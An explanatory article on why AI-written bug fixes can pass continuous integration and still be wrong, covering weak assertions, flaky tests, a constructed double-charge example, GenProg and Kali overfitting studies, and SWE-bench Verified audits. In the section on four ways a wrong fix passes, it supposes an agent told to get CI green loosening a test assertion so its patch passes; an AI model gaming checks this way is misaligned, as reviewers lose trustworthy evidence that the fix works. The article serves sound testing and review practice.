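# When AI-generated fixes pass CI and are still wrong: weak assertions, flaky tests, timeouts, and what to check before merging

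## What a green CI run does and does not establish

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every proposed change to a piece of software, and the result determines or informs the team's decision to merge it. Developers call a run green when every test passes and red when any test fails. The practice comes from Extreme Programming, an approach to software development that made testing part of a programmer's ordinary work. The essay *Continuous Integration* (2024), first published in 2001, uses the term only for teams whose members merge their work into one shared codebase at least daily. Everyday usage covers any automatic build and test of a change.

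Developers generally accept that tests don't catch everything. The essay's case for tests is that imperfect ones, run often, are much better than perfect ones that never get written. But a passing run is hard to interpret because tests cover only part of what the software should do, so a change can pass them all and still be wrong. Teams now rely on tests to judge many changes written by AI systems.

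### From bug report to merge

A fix usually starts with a bug report. A developer finds steps that reproduce the bug on demand, then writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, to remove it. She opens a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the changed lines and comment on them. A CI service fetches the changed code, builds it on a separate machine, runs the tests and posts the result beside the pull request. According to GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, a project hosted there can require passing checks and a set number of approving reviews from people before a merge.

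An AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can do most of this itself. GitHub explains that a user can assign a bug report or feature request to its Copilot agent, which plans the work, opens the pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review. Anthropic's *Fix bugs*, a set of instructions for using its Claude model from the chat program Slack, includes a sample request to reproduce a bug, fix it and open a draft pull request. The request ends, "Done means CI is green and the PR links back here." Anthropic says this gives the agent a finish line it can check for itself. That is a reasonable rule for when the agent should stop, and the draft still waits for a person, but a green CI run does not establish that the bug is gone.

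### What the run computes

A CI run executes a selection of tests in one environment and compares each outcome with some standard of correctness. The choice of tests, the environment, and the standard each limit what a green result establishes.

Teams limit which tests run in CI to save time. *Continuous Integration* recommends a first build of about ten minutes, which teams achieve partly by replacing slow components with stand-ins. Mocks, a common kind, return answers set by the test and record how the code called them. The essay accepts that this first build will miss bugs that arise from larger interactions, particularly those with the real database. A second, slower build can include tests for these bugs, but it can take a couple of hours and may not run after every change. A green result can also include jobs that never ran. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, GitHub reports a skipped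 job as "Success" and allows the merge even if the project requires that job.

Any difference between the test machine and the machines customers use can cause failures that testing will not reproduce. The essay suggests, for instance, that software meant for phones on bad wifi should also be tested on a bad connection. Such differences also affect timeouts, the time limits after which a waiting operation or a running test counts as failed. A mock answers at once, so a timeout in the product's code never fires under test unless the test forces it. An overloaded test machine can also make sound code exceed a time limit, which is one source of flaky tests, those that both pass and fail on the same version of the code.

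A green run also depends on the test oracle, the standard that decides whether a test run counts as correct. The oracle may be the program's exit code or a reference output, but most often it is an assertion, a statement in the test that compares what the program did with what the test's author expected. Anything the assertion leaves out of the comparison goes unchecked, even though the code ran. Coverage does not reveal these gaps, because it is the share of code lines that the tests execute, whether or not any assertion checks the result. A suite with no assertions could reach 100% coverage and would fail only if something crashed.

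### Plausible patches and correct ones

A fix should be judged against the specification, which is what the software is supposed to do, whether someone wrote it down or only the developers understand it. Research on automated program repair, in which software generates patches, therefore distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch passes the tests used to judge it, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) adopts the term in this sense. A correct patch does what the specification requires on all inputs, including those the tests don't cover.

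Specifications are rarely complete, so researchers often need another way to judge whether a patch is correct. *ComPass* (2026) counts a plausible patch as correct if it behaves the same as the fix the developers intended. Otherwise it calls the patch overfitting, because the patch fits the available tests and may not hold up beyond them. In practice, researchers usually compare the patch with a reference patch, the fix that the project's own developers merged. This comparison is imperfect because the developers' fix can itself contain a mistake, and the specification may allow behaviours other than the one they chose.

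*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states that passing developer-written tests is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. It is necessary only if the tests are fair. A test that demands the exact wording of an error message will fail a good patch that words it differently. A check can therefore pass an incorrect patch (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). These terms are safer than "false positive", which *SWE-ABS* uses for false acceptance but many testers use for a test that fails on sound code. Making a test stricter tends to reduce false acceptance at the risk of more false rejection.

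Tests provide two kinds of evidence about a fix. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, which is evidence that the reported symptom is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes before the fix and must still pass after it, as evidence that the patch has not broken something else. Wang and colleagues explain that SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports and feature requests for measuring AI coding systems, requires at least one fail-to-pass test per task and adds pass-to-pass tests where they exist.

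### A constructed example: the double charge

The following case is invented, though the fault in it is a familiar one in payment software. A shop's program asks a payment gateway, the outside service that takes the money, to charge a customer. Now and then the request times out and the customer gets an error page. An AI agent receives the bug report and proposes a retry, along with a test:

```python
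def pay(gateway, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return gateway.charge(amount, timeout=5)
        except Timeout:
            pass                        # the fix: try again
    raise PaymentFailed()

def test_payment_survives_a_timeout():
    gateway = Mock()
    gateway.charge.side_effect = [Timeout(), Reply(status="ok")]
    assert pay(gateway, 40).status == "ok"
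```

The second line of the test sets the mock to time out on the first call and return "ok" on the second. The old code made a single call, so the timeout would have propagated and the test would have failed. The test passes with the loop, which makes it a fail-to-pass test, and CI is green.

A timeout does not establish that a request failed on the server. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, lists three ways a request can fail: the connection may never open, it may break while the server is working, or it may break after the server has finished but before the reply arrives. In the third case, the money has already moved. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a client may be unable to tell whether the server executed the request, even after the connection is restored. In the constructed case, the reply is late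 rather than lost. The gateway charges $40 but takes six seconds to reply, and the shop's program gives up after five and retries. The gateway then charges another $40 and returns "ok".

The assertion checks the value `pay` returns, which is only the reply to the last request. The customer pays once if the first request never arrived, but twice if it arrived and the reply was late. `pay` returns the same value, with status "ok", in both cases, so no assertion on that value alone can tell them apart. The mock records two calls, but not whether either one took money.

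An obvious repair is to assert that the program called `charge` exactly once. That would catch the double charge, and it would also reject every retry, including the safe kind. Leach describes the safe kind. The client creates a unique label for the operation, an idempotency key, and sends the same key with each attempt. A server that has already completed the operation recognises the key and sends back the stored result without charging again. A correct fix may therefore call the gateway twice and charge once, and the test has to count charges:

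```python
class LateReplyGateway:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls, self.charges = 0, {}

    def charge(self, amount, timeout, key=None):
        self.calls += 1
        self.charges[key or self.calls] = amount   # same key, same charge
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise Timeout()                        # money taken, reply late
        return Reply(status="ok")

def test_customer_pays_once():
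    gateway = LateReplyGateway()
    assert pay(gateway, 40).status == "ok"
    assert len(gateway.charges) == 1               # exactly one charge
```

The agent's patch sends no key, so `charges` has two entries and the last line fails. If a patch creates one key before the loop and passes it to every attempt, `charges` has one entry and the test passes. The test correctly fails if the patch creates a new key inside the loop, which is an easy mistake to make. Stripe notes that its client libraries can generate keys for their own retries, but an application that retries across separate calls has to create the key and supply it each time.

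Charging a customer only once per purchase was always part of the specification, though quite possibly nobody had written it down because everyone on the team took it for granted.

### Four ways a wrong fix passes

A wrong fix can pass CI in four ways. The tests may never execute the faulty behaviour, or they may execute it with an assertion too weak to detect it. Someone may dismiss a failure as flaky or rerun the test until it passes. The test itself may also have changed. With small alterations, the payment example can go wrong in each of these ways.

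If the project had only tested `pay` with a mock that responds immediately, no timeout would occur, the retry would never run, and the patch would pass CI untested. Yu and colleagues call this a coverage gap. It is the easiest of the four to find because a coverage tool can list the lines of a patch that no test ran. However, the tool will also mark a faulty line as covered when the tests only run it with inputs that don't trigger the fault.

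The agent's own test has a weak assertion, even though it runs every line of the retry except the final `raise`. A test catches a fault only if the faulty code runs and produces a wrong value or effect, and an assertion checks that value or effect. Yu and colleagues use the term "semantic blind spot" for a test that accepts superficially right behaviour without checking what lies behind it. *Continuous Integration* offers a thought experiment for judging a whole suite: imagine an imp that comments out lines and reverses conditions in the product's code, and ask whether it could do any damage without making a test fail. Mutation testing automates this by planting small faults and checking whether the tests catch them.

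A wrong fix can be merged even when a test catches the fault, if the failure is dismissed. Say the project also has a nightly test that uses the gateway's real practice system, where replies are sometimes late. After the patch, this test finds one charge on some nights and two on others, so it passes and fails on the same code. That looks like a flaky test, and a developer who has seen dozens of harmless failures will be tempted to rerun it. Many CI set-ups rerun failed tests automatically and keep the pass, so an intermittent fault needs only one passing run to go unnoticed. Rerunning until green breaks the essay's rule that "99.9% green is still red".

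Finally, the patch may alter the test. It can loosen an assertion, delete a test, mark it as skipped or raise its time limit. Suppose the project already had a test asserting exactly one call to `charge`. The retry makes that test fail, and an agent told to get CI green might change "exactly one call" to "at least one call". Such edits are hard to police because some change to that test is right. A keyed retry would also break it, and the proper edit is to count charges instead of calls. Programmers routinely change tests along with code, so a flat ban on test edits would block good work. Unlike the essay's imp, a coding agent with write access to the repository can often edit the tests.

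### When a machine proposes the fix

All of this can happen to a human programmer, who also tends to stop when the tests pass. One difference is that an AI system may use the test results to guide its search for a fix. OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex coding agent, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

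In a simple model, retrying a fix until CI passes makes a green run more likely but does not make a green patch more likely to be correct. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *c*, wrong but able to pass the tests with probability *w*, and otherwise fails, and the search stops at the first green run. Assume also that the attempts are independent and that the tests reject no correct patch. The chance of a green run within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The share of green patches that are wrong is *w*/(*c* + *w*), which does not depend on *n*. For a hard bug, *c* and *w* might both be 2%. A single attempt then almost always ends in red, and the team learns that the tool has no fix. With fifty attempts, the team gets a green run instead of that warning about 87% of the time, and half of those green patches are wrong. Real agents read the failure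 messages between attempts, so their attempts are not independent. The messages may lead them to the cause of the bug, or only to a change that satisfies the assertion.

The other difference is volume. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains how to run several coding tasks at the same time, and how to have Claude monitor a pull request and push a fix when a check fails. *Fix bugs* includes a standing instruction to try every report that arrives in a channel and open a draft for each bug the agent can reproduce. People can't read patches correspondingly faster, so teams have reason to be selective about what they read, and CI results are the easiest way to choose. One of Anthropic's sample prompts asks Claude to tag a person only if something failed, so that green results "land quietly in the thread". This works well for catching red runs, but a false acceptance is always a green run,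 so nobody is tagged to look at it. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* also describes an optional auto-merge setting. Unless the project requires an approving review, that setting could let a patch like the double charge into the shared code before anyone has read the loop.

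## GenProg, 2012–2015: fixes accepted on an exit code

Well before language models could program, researchers were accepting machine-written fixes because they passed tests. One prominent tool was GenProg, which repairs C programs. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software, including the PHP interpreter and libtiff, a library for TIFF image files. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects.

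### How the search works

GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the defect. It then generates candidate patches and runs the tests on each one, an approach called generate-and-validate.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg searches for a fix. GenProg first finds the statements that run during the failing tests, since the fault is probably among them. It then edits them at random, either deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the program. It never writes new statements, on the theory that logic a programmer got wrong in one place is likely to be right in another. It scores each candidate based on how many tests it passes, favours the high scorers, combines and alters them, and tests the results. The search ends when a candidate passes every test or time runs out.

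RSRepair and AE are related tools that search for patches differently from GenProg. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, tries one random edit at a time and drops a candidate as soon as a test fails. AE is deterministic and tries to recognise equivalent candidates. All three tools accept a patch when every test passes, and they have no information about the specification beyond those tests.

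### What the tests compared

Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the test suites' inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches produced correct output even on those inputs, although the patches had passed the tests.

The test oracle was at fault. When a program ends, it gives the operating system a number called the exit code, and 0 conventionally means success. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the exit code was 0, without checking the image. A patched tool that quit immediately with code 0 would have passed them. Qi and colleagues call this kind of check a weak proxy because it tests for a property that may not accompany correct output. It let through 137 wrong patches out of the 155 GenProg produced for libtiff. As far as Qi and colleagues could establish, libtiff's own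 developers wrote the scripts, so the weakness was already in the tests before GenProg used them.

PHP's test script was a PHP program, and GenProg's test harness, the code that launches the tests, ran that script on the patched interpreter. A bad patch could therefore break the program that was supposed to report the failure. The harness also checked only part of the status that the operating system returned, and that part was 0 after certain crashes as well as after a success. As a result, a patch that crashed the interpreter could pass even though nobody had edited the tests.

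Qi and colleagues reserve the word "plausible" for patches that produce correct output on every input in the suite, so a patch accepted only on its exit code does not count. By that standard, GenProg's 414 published patches divide as follows:

- 304 produced wrong output on at least one input that was already in the suite.
- 105 were plausible but incorrect.
- 5 were correct.

A sound oracle would have rejected the 304 fixes using the suite's existing inputs. Catching the other 105 would have required new inputs, because their output was correct on all the existing ones.

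### A deleted overflow check

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Some removed a statement or a block, and others inserted an early return or exit so that the code never ran. Qi and colleagues describe a common pattern in which one test exposes a fault in a feature that no other test uses, so removing the feature makes the failure go away.

One libtiff defect was in a check for integer overflow. Programs store integers in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large to fit wraps round to a smaller number. In 32 bits, for example, 65,536 × 65,537 comes out as 65,536 instead of about 4.3 billion. If this happens when a program calculates how much memory it needs, the program can reserve far too little and then write past the end of it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. libtiff's developers had coded the check incorrectly, so it also fired when it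 should not have.

One input in the test suite triggered the check when it shouldn't have. The proper repair was to correct the check, but GenProg's patches removed it, and the failing test then passed with the right output. The other tests also passed, because none of them contained an input that the check should stop. Removing the check reopened a known security hole that let remote attackers run arbitrary code. One more test, with a size that really did overflow, would have caught the removal.

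Other deletions broke ordinary operations such as decompressing files. Qi and colleagues argue that a thin test suite may be good enough for human developers, who, unlike an automatic search, know what the software is for and want the patch to be correct.

These patches could still look good to a reader. An earlier study with human participants had found GenProg's patches at least as easy to maintain as human-written ones. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of the patches only remove code, and they see no indication of whether the participants noticed that the patches were wrong.

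### Kali, a tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues built Kali to see what a search limited to deletion could achieve. It can make an `if` condition always true or always false, insert an early return, or remove a statement or block. This leaves fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, compared with what appear to be tens of thousands for the older tools. Qi and colleagues ran Kali on the same 105 defects, with the faults in the test scripts and harness corrected.

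| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 | – |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Plausible patches that only delete functionality | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 | all, by design |

Kali did at least as well as every tool it was compared with, although it cannot add any logic to a program. This makes it a useful baseline. Deletion alone passes the tests for 27 defects, so passing those tests is poor evidence that a tool can repair anything. Deletion is occasionally the right fix, and for two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers had also just deleted an `if` statement. Even the wrong patches often help locate the defect. For the libtiff overflow defect, Kali changed the same line as the developers did.

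Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did rather than bugs. They also examined only the first five RSRepair patches for each defect. The pattern extends beyond these C programs. Qi and colleagues cite a study of Java bugs by Durieux and colleagues, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches from GenProg, Kali and a third tool were undoubtedly correct.

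### Better tests, no patches

Qi and colleagues checked whether stronger tests would lead GenProg to correct patches. They corrected the scripts and the harness, added tests that exposed the faults in the earlier plausible patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, and all 13 were wrong. After Qi and colleagues added two more tests to expose those, GenProg produced no patches.

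They offer two possible explanations. One is that GenProg's search space, the set of patches it can express, contains no correct patch for most of these defects. The search space of SPR, a later repair tool, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's. The other explanation is that the search has nothing to guide it and becomes little more than guesswork. Most of the defects cause only one test to fail, so a nearly correct candidate may score no better than the unpatched program. Consistent with this, RSRepair's developers reported that their random search found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

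In the retry model from the previous section, this is the case where *c*, the chance of a correct attempt, is close to zero. Stronger tests reduce *w*, the chance of a wrong patch that passes, and the search correctly returns no patch. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar limit for 224 Java bugs. Automatically generated tests could change which patch a tool produced but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

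### Measuring overfitting with a second test suite

Qi and colleagues judged the correctness of each patch individually, while Smith and colleagues measured correctness on a larger scale with a method from machine learning, where researchers train a model on one set of data and evaluate it on another. Smith and colleagues considered a patch overfitted if it passed the tests that guided the repair but failed others.

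Smith and colleagues needed programs with two independent test suites, so they collected 998 faulty versions of six small homework programs from an introductory C course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements. Smith and colleagues produced the other mainly with Klee, which generates tests to cover every branch of a program, in this case the instructor's solution. They then ran GenProg and RSRepair, without the Klee tests, on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests.

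GenProg found a patch that passed the tests it was given for 59.9% of these programs, and RSRepair for 57.1%. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-back tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were as likely to break held-back tests as to fix them. This matters for CI because the shared code of a healthy project normally passes nearly all its tests.

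One of their examples is a function that should return the median of three numbers. For this repair Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, so GenProg worked with six Klee tests, of which the student's program failed one. One of the resulting patches included this rule:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The rule returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, so for 6, 2 and 8 it returns 8 instead of the median, 6. The patch still passed all six tests, because only one of them, with the inputs 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number is the median. On the instructor's seven tests, the student's original program failed one and the patched program failed two.

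Suites with higher coverage led to better patches. Patches built on the instructor's tests also did much better on the Klee tests than patches built on the Klee tests did on the instructor's. The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' final programs and the tools' patches. The programs are tiny, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the percentages may not carry over to large software. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in semantics-based repair, where a tool analyses what the code computes and constructs a patch to match, rather than editing at random.

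### The same gap with language models

A language model can write new logic instead of only reusing code already in the program, as GenProg does. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, tested how much this helps on 200 regression bugs, in which a change to the software breaks something that used to work. Java versions of GenProg and Kali repaired none of the 150 Java bugs in the set. The best results came from GPT-4o when it received the faulty function, the test failures and the change that had introduced the bug, and could revise its answer after each failed attempt. Its patches passed the tests for 107 of the 200 bugs. Only 39 were correct, judged by equivalence to the developers' fix, so about 64% of the passing patches were wrong.

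Test feedback increased the number of passing patches more than the number of correct ones. When GPT-4o wasn't shown the change that had caused each Java bug, it passed the tests for 35 bugs from single prompts and 60 with feedback, but the number of correct patches rose only from 13 to 18. Ho and colleagues suspect that the feedback leads the model to overfit. In one case, it wrote part of a timestamp at a position that was right only when the nanoseconds had nine digits. When the model could also see the change that had caused the bug, feedback barely lowered the share of passing patches that were correct.

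Ho and colleagues then sorted 59 failures of this best configuration by cause. They attributed 14 (23.73%) to a weak test suite, such as a patch that deleted a check for whether a file exists. The largest category, at 44.07%, was a wrong diagnosis of the bug. The 59 failures include patches that never passed the tests, so 23.73% is not the rate at which the tests accepted wrong patches. All these figures come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that rewrote one function at a time, so they are a poor guide to how often newer agents fail.

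Another deletion closely resembles the libtiff case. The developers of zip4j, a Java library for ZIP archives, had added a check that skipped any entry with a compressed size of zero, to prevent errors when reading certain files. But some valid entries give a size of zero at the start and supply the real size later, in a record called a data descriptor. As a result, the library read only one of the six entries in a test archive. GPT-4o correctly traced the failure to the check and deleted it, so the tests passed but the library lost the protection the check had provided. The developers kept the check and limited it to entries without a data descriptor.

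## SWE-bench Verified: fixes that pass the tests and behave differently

GenProg searched for patches by running the tests on one candidate after another. SWE-bench gives an AI system a bug report and the code from before the fix, and runs its hidden tests only after the system submits a patch, so the system can't fit its patch to those tests by trial and error. Researchers have still found many passing patches that are wrong, and many tests that fail correct patches.

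### How the benchmark judges a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request that the developers of a popular Python project merged to resolve an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or feature request. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, then selected 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests to form SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of these tasks come from the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the 500 in under an hour each.

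The developers' pull request also changed some of the project's test files. To judge a patch, the benchmark copies in those changes, applies the patch and runs the changed test files. The patch counts as correct if it passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in those files. As Wang and colleagues point out, the benchmark runs none of the project's other test files, even if the patch affects code that they test. A project that runs its whole test suite in CI checks patches more strictly.

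An agent can't pass by weakening these tests, because the benchmark uses the developers' versions. This can also cause good work to fail. A model might reasonably rename a function throughout the project, but the developers' tests would still call it by its old name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research organisation runs the benchmark, explains that its prompt tells models to leave the tests alone to avoid this problem.

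AI companies relied heavily on the resulting scores. By September 2025 the public leaderboard had 133 entries, with a top score of 76.8%, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). The paper also reports that software engineering papers typically separate correct patches from those that only pass the tests, while papers aimed at AI researchers report only the passes. OpenAI stopped reporting its SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests reject correct solutions and models have seen some of the answers in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

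### Rerunning all the developers' tests

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches from three AI tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, that had passed the benchmark. For each patch, they ran every available test file in the project, first with the AI tool's patch and then with the reference patch. They looked for tests that failed with the AI tool's patch but passed with the reference patch. To filter out flaky tests, they ran each of these tests 20 more times with the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

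The full suite failed 68 of the 877 patches, or 7.8%. Removing them lowers the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

One of the failures was a CodeStory patch for django-13279, an issue that asked Django to write session data in an older format under a certain setting. The patch passed the tests in the changed files but failed a test in another file, which covers the function that reads the old format. The patch apparently wrote data that the existing function couldn't decode.

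Wang and colleagues recommend running all the developers' tests by default and excluding only those that don't check the software's behavior.

### How PatchDiff looks for differences

If the reference patch is right, an incorrect patch must behave differently from it on some input, though perhaps not on one that the developers thought to test. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find such inputs. This is a form of differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for differences in behaviour. PatchDiff works as follows:

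1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that a patch changed. The first function in the chain outside the test files becomes a target. Developers test that function directly, so they probably have definite expectations of it.
3. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains to the changed code.
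4. For each target, it gives the language model GPT-4o mini both patches, example call chains and the surrounding code, with unrelated functions removed. The prompt asks for a test file that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model writes ten versions.
5. If a test file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets up to two rounds to repair it.
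6. It discards tests that reach the changed code by way of some other function, then runs the rest 20 times with each patch. A test survives if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last step removes many flaky tests but not all of them. A test that fails 5% of the time with either patch has about a 46% chance of being kept, because it can pass all 20 runs with one patch and fail at least once with the other. Wang and colleagues later inspected tests by hand and report two invalid ones, both invalid for a reason other than flakiness.

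PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these, 215 had passed the full developer suite.

| | CodeStory | LearnByInteract | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the benchmark (500 tasks) | 311 | 301 | 265 |
| Of these, failed the full developer suite | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| Of these, behaved differently under PatchDiff | 91 | 97 | 72 |
| Different under PatchDiff but passed the full suite | 74 | 81 | 60 |

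Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose Python version those tools support. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found them in 56 patches. The comparison is weaker evidence for PatchDiff's method than it seems, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40. Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of running such tools on real projects.

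### A silenced check in sympy

One difference PatchDiff found was in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its `Point2D` class represents a point in the plane and does not allow imaginary coordinates. sympy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but users can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. Issue sympy-22714 reported that creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off caused an imaginary-coordinates error, although neither coordinate is imaginary.

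The fault lay in how the check used `im`, the function for the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation on, `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, `im` returns something that Python treats as true whatever the number, so the check fires on ordinary coordinates too. Slightly simplified, the original check and the two patches look like this:

```python
# original check
if any(c.is_number and im(c) for c in coords):
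    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# CodeStory's patch: no check when evaluation is off
if evaluate:
    if any(c.is_number and im(c) for c in coords):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# developers' patch: test explicitly for a non-zero imaginary part
if any(c.is_number and im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

With CodeStory's patch, the point (1, 2) no longer causes an error, so the reported symptom is gone. But with evaluation off, `Point2D` now accepts any imaginary coordinate as well. The benchmark's tests didn't try one. PatchDiff's test did, and its central call can be written as a permanent test:

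```python
def test_imaginary_coordinate_without_evaluation():
    with raises(ValueError):
        Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)     # I is the imaginary unit
```

The developers' patch passes this test and CodeStory's fails it.

This is the same mistake as GenProg's removal of libtiff's overflow check, but harder to spot in review because `if evaluate:` looks like sensible handling of a special case. Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of `im` and `is_zero` before they could tell which patch was right. The test makes the error obvious and will also catch later patches that repeat it.

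### From 22 wrong patches to an estimate of 11%

Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 divergent patches and judged them by hand, using the issue, the project's code and both sets of test results. They found 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect and 4 (5.2%) correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 (66.2%) were correct.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches, like the sympy one, did what the issue asked but broke something else. Six fixed the problem for only some of the inputs the issue covered. Three included an unnecessary change that did harm, such as a repeated line in a Django patch that put duplicate entries in a list. Two contained plain coding errors, including trying to catch an undefined exception type. The tests missed these errors because they never ran those lines.

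The tools more often changed too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from behaviour that the AI tool had changed and the developers hadn't. In only 4 did it come from behaviour that the developers had changed and the tool hadn't. Faulty additions account for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches, so Wang and colleagues advise extra care with patches that change more than the issue requires.

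To estimate the error rate among all 877 patches, the paper assumes that the sample is typical of the 260, which gives about 74 incorrect patches (260 × 22/77). Adding the 23 patches that failed the full developer suite but were not flagged by PatchDiff brings the total to about 97 of 877, which the paper gives as 11.0%. The tools passed 58.5% of the benchmark's tasks on average, and 11.0% of that is 6.4 percentage points. The paper's text gives the score inflation as 6.4 points, while its abstract gives 6.2. The 6.4 figure is the one consistent with the paper's other numbers.

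The estimate is rough. The paper reports a sampling margin of 9.39 percentage points either way, which would put the overall rate between about 8% and 14%. More importantly, the calculation treats all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the rate would be about 31%. The calculation also leaves out any incorrect patches that neither the full suite nor PatchDiff exposed.

A team that runs its full suite in CI would have caught some of these patches. Of the 77 in the sample, 66 had passed the full suite, and 11 of those were certainly incorrect. Applying that proportion to all 215 such patches gives about 36, or 4% of the 877. This again excludes the undecided cases, so 4% is closer to a minimum than a best guess. The estimate is also based on older tools, which scored between 53.0% and 62.2%. OpenAI puts the best score as of February 2026 at 80.9%, and newer systems may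 make different mistakes.

### When the issue leaves the choice open

Wang and colleagues couldn't judge the 51 undecided patches because the issues lacked enough detail. One example is matplotlib-25311, from a charting library. A user couldn't save a figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects, because pickle can't store the canvas the figure is drawn on. CodeStory's patch left the canvas out when saving and set it to an empty value on loading, which is common practice. The developers' patch kept the canvas accessible after loading. It was unclear from the issue whether this was required, and users who don't need the canvas might never notice that CodeStory's patch is broken for those who do.

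The specification doesn't cover this, so a new test can't help until somebody decides what the software should do. An assertion that the canvas must be accessible would enforce the developers' choice and reject patches that made another reasonable one. Brand and Denain warn that tests which only the reference patch can pass may make a task impossible. Any attempt to strengthen a benchmark's tests carries the same risk, including Yu and colleagues' attempt in *SWE-ABS*.

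An AI tool's patch can also handle an input better than the developers' patch does. In sympy-23262, the task was to fix how sympy turns a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, into Python code. A tuple with one element needs a comma before the closing parenthesis. The developers' patch always adds that comma, so an empty tuple comes out as `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The patch from LearnByInteract, an AI tool, leaves the comma out when the tuple is empty. Wang and colleagues use the two patches to illustrate divergent implementations.

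In a working project, an agent or reviewer who notices that an issue leaves a question open can ask the person who reported it. Wang and colleagues would like AI tools to detect such gaps and ask about them. The benchmark has nobody to answer, though METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) later reported project maintainers' reviews of patches that passed.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

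In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI looked mainly at the opposite error, where tests reject correct fixes. It started with the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 tasks, or 59.4% of the 138.

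The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In pylint-4551, users of a code-checking tool wanted its diagrams to show Python's type annotations. The test file imports `get_annotation`, a function the developers wrote for their own fix and that the issue doesn't mention. A patch that draws correct diagrams but gives the function a different name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

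In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

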